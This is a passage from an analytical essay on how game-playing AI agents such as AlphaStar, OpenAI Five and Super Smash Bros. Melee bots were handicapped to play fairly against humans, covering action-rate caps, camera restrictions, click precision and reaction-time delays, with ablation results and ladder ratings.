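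Liu goes further and argues that AlphaStar had a large advantage in useful commands. Camera movements made up about a third of its actions and half of its opponents', so he multiplied each side's EPM by the share of actions that were not camera movements. This gave 124 for AlphaStar and 78 for the humans, a gap of 58%. The calculation is doubtful because, according to DeepMind, the game does not count camera movements towards APM. If EPM leaves them out too, Liu subtracted them twice. Without that step, AlphaStar's EPM was 182 and the humans' was 154, a gap of 18%.

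He proposes a cap on EPM, averaged over the last five seconds, instead of on agent actions. A limit of 180 EPM would allow 15 effective actions in that time, and he suggests also trying 150 and 120, hoping that slower agents would learn better strategies. An EPM cap would remove the agent's benefit from clicking efficiently. However, it would depend on how the game decides which actions are effective, and the game has counted actions as effective at a rate of 4,166 a minute. The cap would also allow all 15 actions in a single second.

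### Training agents under different caps

The *Nature* paper includes a test of click rate, which DeepMind's January article lacked. In this ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its effect), DeepMind trained agents under seven different caps and compared their ratings.

The tests used a much smaller training setup than the final AlphaStar. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Each agent played half its training games against its current self and half against earlier versions, favoring those it found hard to beat. The setup did not include exploiters, the agents DeepMind used elsewhere to search for weaknesses. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which the full system's learner would process in a little over two days, whereas the final agents trained for 44 days.

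DeepMind then rated each agent on an Elo scale, using 11,000 full games per rating. Some opponents were agents trained to follow one of 17 chosen strategies, such as attacking early with flying units. The others were the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters from a full training run, all Protoss and weaker than later agents from that run. The scale set a program that never acts at zero, and the strongest built-in opponent in the comparison, called "elite", scored 603.

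The middle columns of the table scale the limit of 22 actions in five seconds by each percentage.

| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per 5 seconds | Actions per minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | no limit | no limit | 1,392 |

An agent needs few actions to play well by this measure. At about 26 a minute, far fewer than a casual player makes, it rated more than 500 points above the elite built-in opponent. Halving AlphaStar's cap lowered its rating by only four points. Performance dropped substantially only below half the cap, although Vinyals and colleagues write more generally that reducing APM substantially reduces performance. On these numbers, DeepMind could have imposed a limit of 11 actions in five seconds and lost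 almost no strength against other agents.

Faster agents did worse, which DeepMind had not expected. Agents with twice the allowance rated 129 points lower than those under the normal cap, and agents with no cap rated 148 points lower. The paper converts a rating difference d into a chance of winning with the formula

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400)) ≈ Φ(d/400)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two expressions are not very close. For a difference of 148 points, they give the capped agent a 59% and a 64% chance of beating the uncapped one. That is a moderate advantage, though a remarkable one for the slower side. If the test opponents played under AlphaStar's ordinary cap, the uncapped agents could outpace them and still scored worse.

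DeepMind suggested that fast agents might spend more of their training on refining micro than on learning diverse strategies. This is plausible, because if perfect control of one kind of unit wins most games early in training, the algorithm reinforces that control and the agent gets little practice with anything else. It would then do badly against opponents that use 17 different strategies. TLO saw something similar during development. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and won with one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more diverse very soon after DeepMind restricted its APM.

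But DeepMind didn't test this explanation. TLO was a member of the team, and the system he was watching was also changing in other ways. A direct test would have compared the range of units and strategies that the capped and uncapped agents used. Vinyals and colleagues plotted the units that agents in the full league built, but they didn't do this for the experiment on caps.

The fixed length of training might also explain the result. If the 10 billion steps were agent steps, an agent that acted more often would have used more of them in each game and so finished fewer games. It would also have had to work out which of a longer series of actions had led to the win. Either effect could hold back a fast agent over two days of training but disappear over 44 days. Chance differences between training runs may matter as well. Playing eleven thousand games makes one agent's rating precise, but two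 runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strength, and the paper does not show how large this variation was.

The ablation can't settle the dispute about the matches against people, because no people took part. During training, both sides had the same allowance, so an attack on three fronts met a defender that could respond on all three. A human defender cannot do that, so a burst of precise commands that gains nothing against another program might win a game against a person on the ladder. The results show that raising the cap did not help DeepMind's training method produce a stronger agent in a short run on one map, but they don't show how much worse a finished agent would do against humans if it had to play more slowly.

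Answering that would require one trained agent to play people of known strength under several different caps. In DeepMind's closest test, the imitation-only agent played against itself. It again involved no humans, and the agent had not yet learned to win by fast fighting.

### The games on the public ladder

AlphaStar played people at only one setting of the new cap. The games took place on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which pairs players of similar rating. Opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, which used anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were.

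DeepMind tested three versions with each race. AlphaStar Supervised, which learned only from human games, played 30 games and reached an average MMR of 3,699, above 84% of players. AlphaStar Mid, after 27 days of league training, reached the top 0.5% in 60 games. Its rating was still rising when DeepMind halted the test because the agent was no longer anonymous after 50 games. AlphaStar Final, after 44 days of training, played 30 games with each race. It started from AlphaStar Mid's level and played on several accounts to make it harder to identify.

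For these last games, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the rating themselves from Blizzard's model of match results. The model gives a player rated r the following chance of beating an opponent rated r_i:

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

A player 568 points above an opponent should thus win 84% of the time. AlphaStar's estimated rating was the value of r that made its actual results most likely. As a check, the same method gave TLO a rating of 6,334 from his 200 most recent matches, compared with the 6,336 reported by Battle.net.

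| AlphaStar's race | Games won | MMR | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings fall within Grandmaster. Thirty games is a small sample and leaves a standard error of roughly 130 points for the Terran and Zerg agents, but an error of that size would not move any of the three far down a ladder of about 90,000 players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

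AlphaStar remained very strong on the ladder after the number of actions it was allowed in five seconds had fallen by more than half, which answers one of the complaints about the first matches. The ladder results cannot show how much of its remaining strength came from speed. AlphaStar Final rated more than 2,000 points above AlphaStar Supervised, but league training could have taught it better strategy, better use of its 22 actions in a fight, or both.

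Liu thinks control still decided many games. After watching the replays, he concluded that AlphaStar often won by accumulating small advantages in battle and was almost never at a disadvantage in a fight once it had a large, mixed army. Its planning impressed him much less. In one game, AlphaStar walked its Protoss army back and forth for minutes in front of lurkers, Zerg units that can attack while invisible, and never built a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to build one. Liu picked his examples to illustrate defects, and his impressions do not separate speed from precision. They do fit the EPM figures, in which AlphaStar made at least as many useful actions per minute as its opponents.

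### Later StarCraft II agents

Later agents add some evidence about speed, though few have a published cap. The most useful is Tencent's TStarBot-X, because Han and colleagues measured its action rates and compared them with AlphaStar's. Against humans it averaged 232 APM and 196 EPM, slightly below AlphaStar's Zerg agent. Its peaks were much lower, at 609 APM versus 1,192 and 519 EPM versus 823. It beat two Master players, from the league just below Grandmaster, 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1.

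These results suggest that a program can beat Grandmasters without AlphaStar's highest peak action rates. In other respects the comparison favors TStarBot-X, which played only Zerg against Zerg on one map and had no camera restriction. Han and colleagues could not enter it on the official ladder, so they tested it against four invited players.

Other successors probably played faster. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that its agent defeated Grandmasters in test matches and top professionals in a live event, using far less computation than AlphaStar. Liu gives the agent's average as 250 to 400 APM. He roughly estimates 295 EPM by taking the middle of that range and assuming that SCC wasted the same share of its actions as AlphaStar's Protoss agent. Even 250 APM would be above the averages of AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents. Liu also inferred from videos of its games that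 SCC played without a camera restriction. Beating a professional under those conditions is weaker evidence of good decisions than doing so under AlphaStar's cap. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, claims that its agent DI-star reached parity with top professionals after five weeks of training. A Chinese champion vouches for DI-star's level but works for SenseTime, so this is not an independent test.

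StarCraft II research in 2025 and 2026 has largely moved to language models, for which clicking speed is a less pressing problem. In *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing such models, the agent chooses among five kinds of ready-made action, such as training one of 18 unit types or constructing one of 15 building types. The benchmark deliberately leaves micro out of the model's choices. A cap on the model's decisions would therefore give little indication of how fast its units fight, which depends on the code that carries out the orders.

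EpicStar, the agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), also works at the level of strategy. A language model draws on a memory of earlier episodes to write a description of the plan to follow, and the agent plays against StarCraft II's built-in opponents. The model processed about 75,000 tokens (word fragments) a game, compared with about 518,000 for an earlier method.

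Speed limits could become relevant again as language models gain finer control. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a benchmark that gives models the complete set of low-level actions, supports all three races and lets agents play each other. If a model could command single units as fast as its interface allowed, its win rate would be hard to interpret without a stated action limit, because speed might explain some of its wins, as with AlphaStar.

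## Limits on what the agent sees and how precisely it points

Critics of AlphaStar's first matches objected to what it could see as well as to its speed. In early 2019, Korzekwa surveyed 20 people, mostly friends and colleagues, about what had decided the games against MaNa. They ranked AlphaStar's peak APM and its view of the whole map as the two most important factors. On average they rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10, so the survey is better evidence of people's objections than of what decided the games.

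### The whole map at once

AlphaStar received StarCraft II as data, never as images. In December 2018 it used the raw interface, which listed each visible unit at every step with its position, health and other attributes. It also gave commands by specifying units and coordinates. A person has to move the camera and click on units to get the same information.

The list left out anything hidden by the fog of war. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* compares the view to a camera zoomed out as far as possible. Korzekwa points out that this view saved AlphaStar the actions people use to look around. It also made controlling units in several distant places at once easier, as in the stalker attack from three sides in the fourth game against MaNa.

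Vinyals gave the extra compute needed for training as a reason for doing without a camera. A game took about 1,000 agent moves without camera movements and two to three times as many with them.

DeepMind argued that the agents had something like human attention anyway, because they "switched context" about 30 times a minute, similar to MaNa and TLO. Its article did not define a switch. Even if the count is right, switching limited AlphaStar much less than it limited MaNa. When MaNa turned to his base, he stopped seeing the battle, whereas AlphaStar still received every unit's position and health from both places.

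### The camera window of 2019

The version that played on the public ladder used a camera interface. It still received lists and numbers instead of a picture, but it got full information about opposing units only inside a movable window. Vinyals and colleagues list what the agent received at each step:

| Part of the observation | Contents |
|---|---|
| Up to 512 units and other objects | Type, owner, health, shields, energy, position, time until the next attack, current orders, cargo, progress of construction |
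| Map, as a grid of 128 × 128 cells | Height of the ground, which areas are visible, who owns the units there, alerts for units under attack, where units can walk and build |
| Player | Resources, size of the army, number of idle workers, upgrades |
| Camera and clock | Position of the window, time in the game |

The window measured 32 by 20 in the game's distance units. For an opposing unit outside it, the agent received only the owner, the position and a field called the display type. This field can mark a building as a snapshot, for example, meaning that it was visible earlier but is now covered by fog. It does not give the kind of unit. AlphaStar could therefore locate an enemy unit but not tell whether it was a worker or a siege tank. A human player gets similar information from the coloured dots on the small overview map.

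The restriction covered only the opponent's units. AlphaStar could still read the health and orders of its own units anywhere on the map, which a person can't do without looking at or selecting them.

Camera movements counted toward AlphaStar's action-rate cap. If they made up a third of its actions, as Liu estimated, an agent acting at the cap would have had about 15 of its 22 actions left for commands.

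AlphaStar learned using a value function, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to win from its current position. During training, DeepMind gave this network the opponent's observations, which a human player would not see, as well as the agent's own. In an ablation against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without the extra information. The finished agent played without the value function, so it had no access to its opponent's observations in games against people.

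In October 2019, DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under", including a camera. This fairly describes the kind of limit, but the limits were looser than a person's, especially for giving commands.

### What the camera cost

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the camera by comparing two agents that had learned only by imitating human games. The agent without a camera restriction won 96% of its games against the built-in "elite" opponent, and the agent with one won 87%.

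The camera agent therefore lost more than three times as often. Under the two versions of the paper's formula for converting ratings into win probabilities, the gap corresponds to between 250 and 510 Elo points. By comparison, halving the action-rate cap lowered the rating of a different set of agents by four points. The conversion from win rates to Elo is rough, because win rates against a single weak opponent are a poor measure of strength against better ones, but the camera seems to have been a serious handicap for these agents.

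(The paper gives the same two percentages for a separate experiment. Further training on 16,000 games won by strong players raised an imitation agent's win rate against the elite opponent from 87% to 96%, in games between two Protoss players.)

An agent that goes on to learn from its own games may lose less performance under these limits. In January 2019, DeepMind compared a camera agent with a whole-map agent, training both against the existing league. The camera agent was behind at first but nearly caught up within seven days, and both passed 7,000 MMR.

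Both experiments tested programs against other programs, which probably understates how much the restrictions weaken an agent. The agents in the January league had learned to play against opponents that saw everything, so they had little reason to learn to attack in two places to overload an opponent's attention. Human professionals already know how to do this.

### MaNa's win in the live match

MaNa beat a camera prototype during the broadcast on 24 January 2019. The prototype built a large force of stalkers. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, MaNa won with careful scouting and an overpowering army of immortals. Korzekwa adds that MaNa harassed the agent with small raids to damage and distract it, and exploited its blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

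Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The prototype may have been unable to cope with the camera. It may have had too little training, half as much as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Or AlphaStar may have had obvious flaws all along, and MaNa needed six games to find one. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training were mainly responsible.

The prototype's play supports the camera explanation. It seemed less able than the earlier agents to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. Unlike them, it could not see the whole game at every step, so it had to remember what was happening elsewhere.

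The evidence that the prototype had too little training is weaker than it looks. Korzekwa relies on league results in which agents at that stage of training lost 94% of their games against MaNa's December opponents. But those agents trained while the league was still developing, whereas the prototype trained against an existing league and faced stronger opponents from the start. DeepMind rated the prototype above 7,000 MMR, and its chart of the main league shows agents only approaching that rating after 14 days. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, the prototype was about as strong as the December agents, at least against other programs.

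That makes the third explanation more plausible than Korzekwa allows. An agent can have a high rating within a league and still lose to a tactic that nobody in the league uses. Later versions also had weaknesses of this kind. Korzekwa looked at replays that players posted of ladder games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. In some of them, the agent blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, or kept using a failing strategy. In the game that Liu described, the final agent still had no counter to invisible lurkers after 44 days of training.

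Most likely, MaNa found a gap in the agent's league training, and the camera made that gap easier to exploit. This is a judgment from a single game. To separate the two causes, DeepMind would have needed MaNa to repeat the same raids over several games against an agent with the same training but no camera restriction. It did not publish such a test.

### Clicks that always land

The camera interface put few limits on how AlphaStar gave commands. It never misclicked, because it gave them without a mouse or keyboard. An order to attack a particular wounded stalker in a crowd went to that stalker.

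Counting an agent's actions doesn't capture the advantage of precision. After the first matches, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* noted DeepMind's admission that AlphaStar's actions might be "more precise", and argued that superhuman unit control undermined the idea that it had out-thought its opponents.

The 2019 version of AlphaStar chose target points from a uniform 256 × 256 grid covering the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues report that this grid was coarser than a human's mouse inside the camera window but finer outside it, where a person has to click on the small overview map. AlphaStar could target a particular unit or place a building only within the window, but it could send its army to any point on the map without moving the camera there.

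AlphaStar could also select any set of its units, wherever they were. A person selects units by drawing a box around them, clicking them one by one, or using a control group. Picking the five most damaged stalkers out of a group of twenty takes a person several careful clicks, while AlphaStar could do it as part of the command that moved them away.

This difference helped players recognise the agent. Lowko, a Dutch streamer who played in the Master league, became suspicious of an opponent that did odd things at the end of a lost game. The replay showed that it had used no control groups, which according to Korzekwa is unheard of at that level. Replays from other suspected accounts showed the same thing.

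AlphaStar's list also contained facts that a person has to remember or work out. Vinyals and colleagues name three: the time until a unit can attack again, the armour upgrades of a visible enemy, and units that are standing behind or underneath other units. The first matters most in battle. A unit that has just fired is harmless until its weapon recharges, so a player who knows the remaining time can move into range and back out without being hit. Professionals judge this time by rhythm and experience, but AlphaStar received it as a number.

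Players who discussed the matches online suggested adding random errors to the agent's clicks, with larger errors for faster clicks. Research on pointing offers a model. Fitts's law, a standard result about human movement, predicts the time T that a person needs to hit a target of width W at distance D:

T = a + b · log₂(2D / W)

Here a and b are constants measured for the person and the device. Small or distant targets take longer to hit, and people who hurry miss more often. An interface could use this relationship to delay an agent's clicks or scatter them. Vinyals and colleagues describe no such mechanism. Their grid rounds each target to the nearest point with the same precision however fast the agent acts.

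### The human prior

DeepMind replied that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its off-camera targeting and free selection of units, citing "the human prior", a tendency to play as people do that is fixed before or during training.

Vinyals and colleagues built in this tendency by first training AlphaStar to imitate human games and later penalizing it for drifting away from the imitation agent. AlphaStar also often earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, including the order of the player's first 20 buildings and units.

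The argument behind the reply is reasonable. People generally can't select scattered units in a single movement, so recorded games contain few such commands, and an agent trained to imitate those games gives them a low probability. The penalty then discourages the agent from learning these commands later unless they help it win enough games to outweigh the penalty.

How strongly it discourages them depends on a detail of the mathematics. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

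D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a, and the result is zero when the two sets are identical. Swapping p and q changes the result. Suppose the agent moves a tenth of its probability onto a command that people never give, and shrinks the rest in proportion. If p is the imitation agent, the penalty is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If p is the agent in training, the penalty grows without limit as the imitation agent's probability of giving the command approaches zero. The first version mainly penalizes an agent for giving up human habits, and the second also penalizes it heavily for adding inhuman ones. The paper's description of its methods does not specify which version DeepMind used.

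An ablation shows how much AlphaStar depended on human data. It used the same reduced setup as the tests of different action-rate caps.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies as well | 1,540 |

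An agent trained without human data rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418, although David Silver said in January 2019 that an early version had beaten the built-in opponents through self-play alone. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation agent added only 84 points to its rating. The penalty for straying from human play added another 380. DeepMind's method needed something to keep the agent close to human play throughout training.

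The ablation does not test DeepMind's reply, though, because the reply is about how agents won and the ablation measures only how often. An agent could stay close to human strategy in general and still select units in ways no person could during the few seconds that decided a battle. The most direct test would be to search the ladder replays DeepMind published and count the commands that no person could have given. Vinyals and colleagues report no such count.

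Instead, they cite TLO, who wrote that AlphaStar had "excellent and precise control" but did not feel superhuman, and that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. This is useful evidence about the camera from someone who had also played the first version. But TLO, a member of the team, does not mention selecting units or targeting points off the screen. The lack of control groups in the suspected ladder games also suggests that the agent always selected units directly, but it doesn't show how often the agent chose sets of units that a person could not have selected in time.

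### What OpenAI Five saw

OpenAI Five had no camera restriction. At each agent step, 7.5 times a second, a program converted the visible part of the game state into arrays of numbers and categories for the policy network. Berner and colleagues put each observation at about 16,000 values, compared with around 1,000 for a chess position and 6,000 for a Go position. The network therefore received about 120,000 values a second.

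Five copies of the OpenAI Five network controlled the five heroes. Each copy received almost the same observation, which gave it the whole team's information at every step, including the temporary effects on each unit. A person has to click on a unit to inspect those effects. Human teammates also share their vision, but each person has only one screen, must choose where to point it, and must tell the others about anything they may have missed.

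OpenAI tried to give its agent only information that a human player could obtain, and left out some small pieces that humans can get. The team's record of changes to the agent lists the removal of "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, seven weeks into training and well before the match against OG in April 2019. In October 2018 the team added timers for scheduled events, such as the appearance of runes, which are bonuses that heroes can pick up. A good player also knows these times, but has to watch the clock and remember them during a fight.

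Berner and colleagues say they did not use the picture on the screen because they wanted to study planning and high-level decisions, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computing power. They acknowledge that the agent saw everything at once while a person has to look for it, but they "do not believe" that the differences introduced significant bias into comparisons with human players.

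Both reasons explain why OpenAI used data instead of images, but not why the agent received all the data at once. AlphaStar's camera interface withheld data from outside a window without rendering any images. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind, who had a stake in the comparison, correctly list the missing camera limit among the ways in which OpenAI Five's task was easier than AlphaStar's.

OpenAI's belief that the bias was small is plausible for some parts of Dota 2. A player controls one hero and can keep the camera near it, so a full view saves less effort than it would for a StarCraft player with an army in three places. The full view probably matters more for ambushes, since a person can easily miss an enemy who appears briefly at the far edge of the map, but that enemy is always in the agent's next observation. OpenAI did not train an agent with a restricted view to test its belief.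 Berner and colleagues write that the size and cost of their experiments made it impractical to investigate every detail, and that they settled even some large ones without full ablations.

### Agents that see only the screen

A stricter rule would give the agent only the picture a human player sees. A 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about a StarCraft II agent that received only a video of the screen. According to Korzekwa, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that such an agent would win at least half its games against top players by 2021. In Korzekwa's own 2019 survey, the median forecast was two years until an agent limited to screen pixels, human speed and human reactions would be clearly better than the best players. AlphaStar never met this rule, because even its final version read the game's data directly.

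Racing games have produced a clearer success. In 2024, Miguel Vasco and colleagues at Sony AI presented an agent for Gran Turismo 7 that drives using the view from the car and on-board measurements such as speed. An earlier Sony agent had beaten top human drivers using track data that no sensor on the car could supply. The newer agent used such data only during training, much as AlphaStar's value function used the opponent's observations. It beat the best human drivers in time trials, in which one car is alone on the track.

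This shows that an agent can reach superhuman performance without a list of exact positions. It is weaker evidence about StarCraft or Dota 2, because a driver alone on a track has most of what matters in front of the car and never has to choose between two places to look. The agent also steers and brakes instead of picking small targets with a cursor.

More recent screen-based agents are designed to play many games. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, follows a person's instructions in a range of 3D games, using the picture on the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. NitroGen, a model from NVIDIA and its collaborators, turns video frames into gamepad commands after training on 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. Its developers say it works less well on games that rely on a mouse and keyboard, such as real-time strategy games. Neither agent was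 built to beat professionals at StarCraft II or Dota 2. Musk's proposed camera-only League of Legends match for Grok 5 would come closer to testing whether a screen-based agent can beat professionals.

Restricting an agent to the screen would remove the hidden numbers and the view of the whole map, but the agent could still aim faster and more accurately than a person. A virtual mouse goes exactly where the program sends it, so the rules would also have to limit its speed and accuracy.

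## Reaction-time limits

An agent with a capped action rate and a limited camera can still beat a person by reacting to an event before the person has noticed it. OpenAI and DeepMind both reported their agents' reaction times and presented them as roughly human. Other teams trained agents under a range of delays, which shows more directly how much fast reactions help.

### What makes up a reaction time

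An agent's reaction time has up to three parts. The first is the time between an event and the agent's next observation of the game. The second is the time the computer takes to process the observation, run the policy network and send a command. The third is any delay developers add on purpose, for example by holding each command back for a fixed number of frames.

If an agent observes every f frames, and an event is equally likely to fall on any of them, the event waits (f − 1)/2 frames on average. With D for the computing time and any added delay, also in frames,

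average reaction time = (f − 1)/2 + D

An agent's reaction time is separate from its action rate, so limiting one doesn't limit the other. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, give the example of an agent that acts on every second frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, or 1,800 times a minute. If its developers delay every action by a quarter of a second, the agent still acts 1,800 times a minute, but each action responds to the game as it stood a quarter of a second earlier.

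### OpenAI Five at 80 and 217 milliseconds

The version of OpenAI Five that OpenAI presented in June 2018 reacted in about 80 milliseconds on average. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman explained the figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. The agent observed every fourth frame, so an event was zero to three frames old when the agent saw it, or 1.5 frames on average. The agent could respond on the next frame at the earliest, which brought the average to 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds. Individual reactions would have ranged from 33 to 133 milliseconds.

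In July 2018, before a match against a team of strong players, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time to 200 milliseconds. The company wrote that it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay, because the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

This remark is weak evidence because OpenAI gave no win rates for the two settings and had changed several rules of the agent's games in the same weeks, which would have made a small effect hard to spot. Self-play also hides how much a handicap weakens an agent, as in DeepMind's tests of action-rate caps, because both sides slow down together.

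Berner and colleagues explain that in the final version of OpenAI Five, the game bundles four frames into one observation and sends it to the network. The game then runs for another four frames while the network computes, before carrying out the action. The delay between an event and the response is therefore one to four frames for the bundle to finish plus four for the network, or five to eight frames in total (167 to 267 milliseconds). The average is 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds).

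That is exactly four frames more than Brockman's 2.5. OpenAI did not explain in July 2018 how it had slowed the agent, but letting the game run on during the computation would account for the change. The main reason for letting it run was cost, because expensive computers would have stood idle if the game and the network had waited for each other. Berner and colleagues say they accepted the longer reaction time to use the computers efficiently. They had the agent act on every fourth frame partly to speed up the game and partly to bring its reactions closer to a person's.

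OpenAI also gave each action a "delay" setting, which let the agent choose which of the next four frames to act on. The agent never learned to use it, and OpenAI got better results by having the agent always act on the first frame.

### How fast people react

Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a human one of about 250, the usual laboratory figure for an average person responding to something they see. Reaction times vary between people, and Firoiu and colleagues cite research in which practice, including at video games, shortened them. They take 200 milliseconds as the shortest plausible human delay. People also react somewhat faster to sounds, and Super Smash Bros. Melee professionals sometimes listen for a cue instead of watching for one.

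These figures describe simple reactions, in which a person knows what is coming and has one response ready. A player in a match has to notice an event, recognise it and choose what to do. Hick's law, a standard result in psychology, predicts the time T that a person needs to choose among n equally likely alternatives:

T = a + b · log₂(n + 1)

Here a and b are constants measured for the person and the task. Responses get slower as the number of alternatives grows, but each extra alternative adds less time than the one before.

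In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Teams try to steal each other's flag, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. By one measure, the agents responded to an opponent who had just come into view in 258 milliseconds. Experienced human players took 559 milliseconds, more than twice the laboratory figure. The human time probably includes aiming as well as deciding, but players also have to aim in a real match.

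The 250-millisecond benchmark therefore favors OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates how long people take to react during a Dota game, and that reliable figures for professionals are hard to find. If professionals in a crowded fight were as slow as the Capture the Flag players, the agent would have reacted about 340 milliseconds sooner than they did. The agent's reaction time also did not depend on the state of the game, so it was the same in a ten-hero battle as in a quiet lane.

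An average reaction time also doesn't show how often a player reacts in time. Many spells in Dota 2 take a few tenths of a second to cast, and an opponent who stuns the caster within that time cancels the spell. The agent's slowest reaction is 267 milliseconds, so if it has an instant stun ready, it can cancel a 300-millisecond spell every time. A person who averages 250 milliseconds in a laboratory will sometimes be too late, and more often with nine other heroes on the screen.

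OpenAI Five looked fairer to at least one observer in its April 2019 match against OG. Irpan wrote on his blog that its play resembled that of a human with very good mechanics. He guessed that OpenAI had put a fixed delay between the agent's decisions and their execution, which would let it keep noticing things that are visible for only a fraction of a second. That is close to how the system worked. But OpenAI had set the reaction time to 200 milliseconds before its public matches of August 2018, so if Irpan was comparing the OG match with those, the delay doesn't explain the improvement.

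Rules for newer matches also don't specify how reaction time is measured. The proposed League of Legends match for Grok 5 would limit the agent to reactions no faster than a professional's, which could mean anything from about 200 milliseconds to more than 500, depending on the measure the organisers choose.

### AlphaStar's two delays

AlphaStar's reaction time came partly from its computer and partly from its own choices.

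Part of AlphaStar's reaction time against human opponents was a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing and acting, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to network latency and computation. This delay, equal to two to three game steps, was absent in training.

AlphaStar controlled one part of its reaction time, the wait it requested before each new observation. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, and AlphaStar could not respond to anything that happened during the wait until it ended.

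Adding 110 and 370 does not give AlphaStar's average reaction time, because an event usually arrives partway through a wait. If W is the length of a wait and events arrive at random, the average time left until the next observation is

E[W]/2 + Var(W) / (2 · E[W])

where E[W] is the average wait and Var(W) its variance, a measure of how much the waits differ. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event would go unseen for 185 milliseconds on average, and AlphaStar would respond after about 295. Unequal waits make the figure larger, because an event is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one. If the standard deviation of the waits equalled their average, the typical reaction would take about 480 milliseconds.

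AlphaStar reacted to random surprises about as slowly as a person, or more slowly. But most of the events that decide a StarCraft game happen during battles, when an agent can expect them and shorten its waits between observations. With the shortest wait, one game step of 45 milliseconds, an event would go unseen for about 22 milliseconds, and the response would take effect roughly 130 milliseconds after the event. If AlphaStar had to finish each step before starting the next, the response time would be nearer 165 milliseconds. Both times are shorter than the fastest plausible human reaction.

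It is doubtful that the wait AlphaStar chose counts as a restriction, because nothing in the interface stopped it from choosing short waits wherever they won games. However, AlphaStar had to commit to a wait before it knew what would happen, much as a player takes a risk by looking away from the army. Its training on human games presumably kept its waits fairly close to human ones. The action-rate cap also discouraged long runs of short waits, since 22 actions in five seconds is an average of one every 227 milliseconds.

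These pressures made fast reactions less common but did not rule them out. The only firm lower limit was the 110 milliseconds of latency, which a faster computer would have reduced. Vinyals and colleagues published the distribution of AlphaStar's wait times over whole games, but judging its reaction speed would require the wait times it chose in battle.

### Playing Melee with a delay

Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game, tests reflexes much more than StarCraft or Dota because two characters fight at close range and the game runs at 60 frames a second. According to Firoiu and colleagues, a rule-based bot written by one programmer plays almost perfectly against people in a limited setting by exploiting its unlimited reaction speed.

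*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. Critics objected mainly to its reaction speed. The researchers replied that its character, Captain Falcon, was perhaps the popular character least able to benefit from fast reactions, because his attacks take around 15 frames to become active. They also trained agents with a delay of k frames, whose networks received the last k + 1 frames and the actions taken on them. Agents with a delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames, only 100 to 167 milliseconds.

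Firoiu and colleagues studied the problem more systematically the next year. They put each action the agent chose at the back of a queue, and the game carried out the action at the front. A queue of length d delayed every action by d agent steps. The agent could see the queue, so it knew which actions were still to come.

Researchers trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames each, with delays from zero to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays gave lower scores, though the pattern was less clear in Ms. Pac-Man. They then trained Super Smash Bros. Melee agents for a day against the game's strongest built-in opponent, with delays from zero to 250 milliseconds. As the delay grew, these agents learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards.

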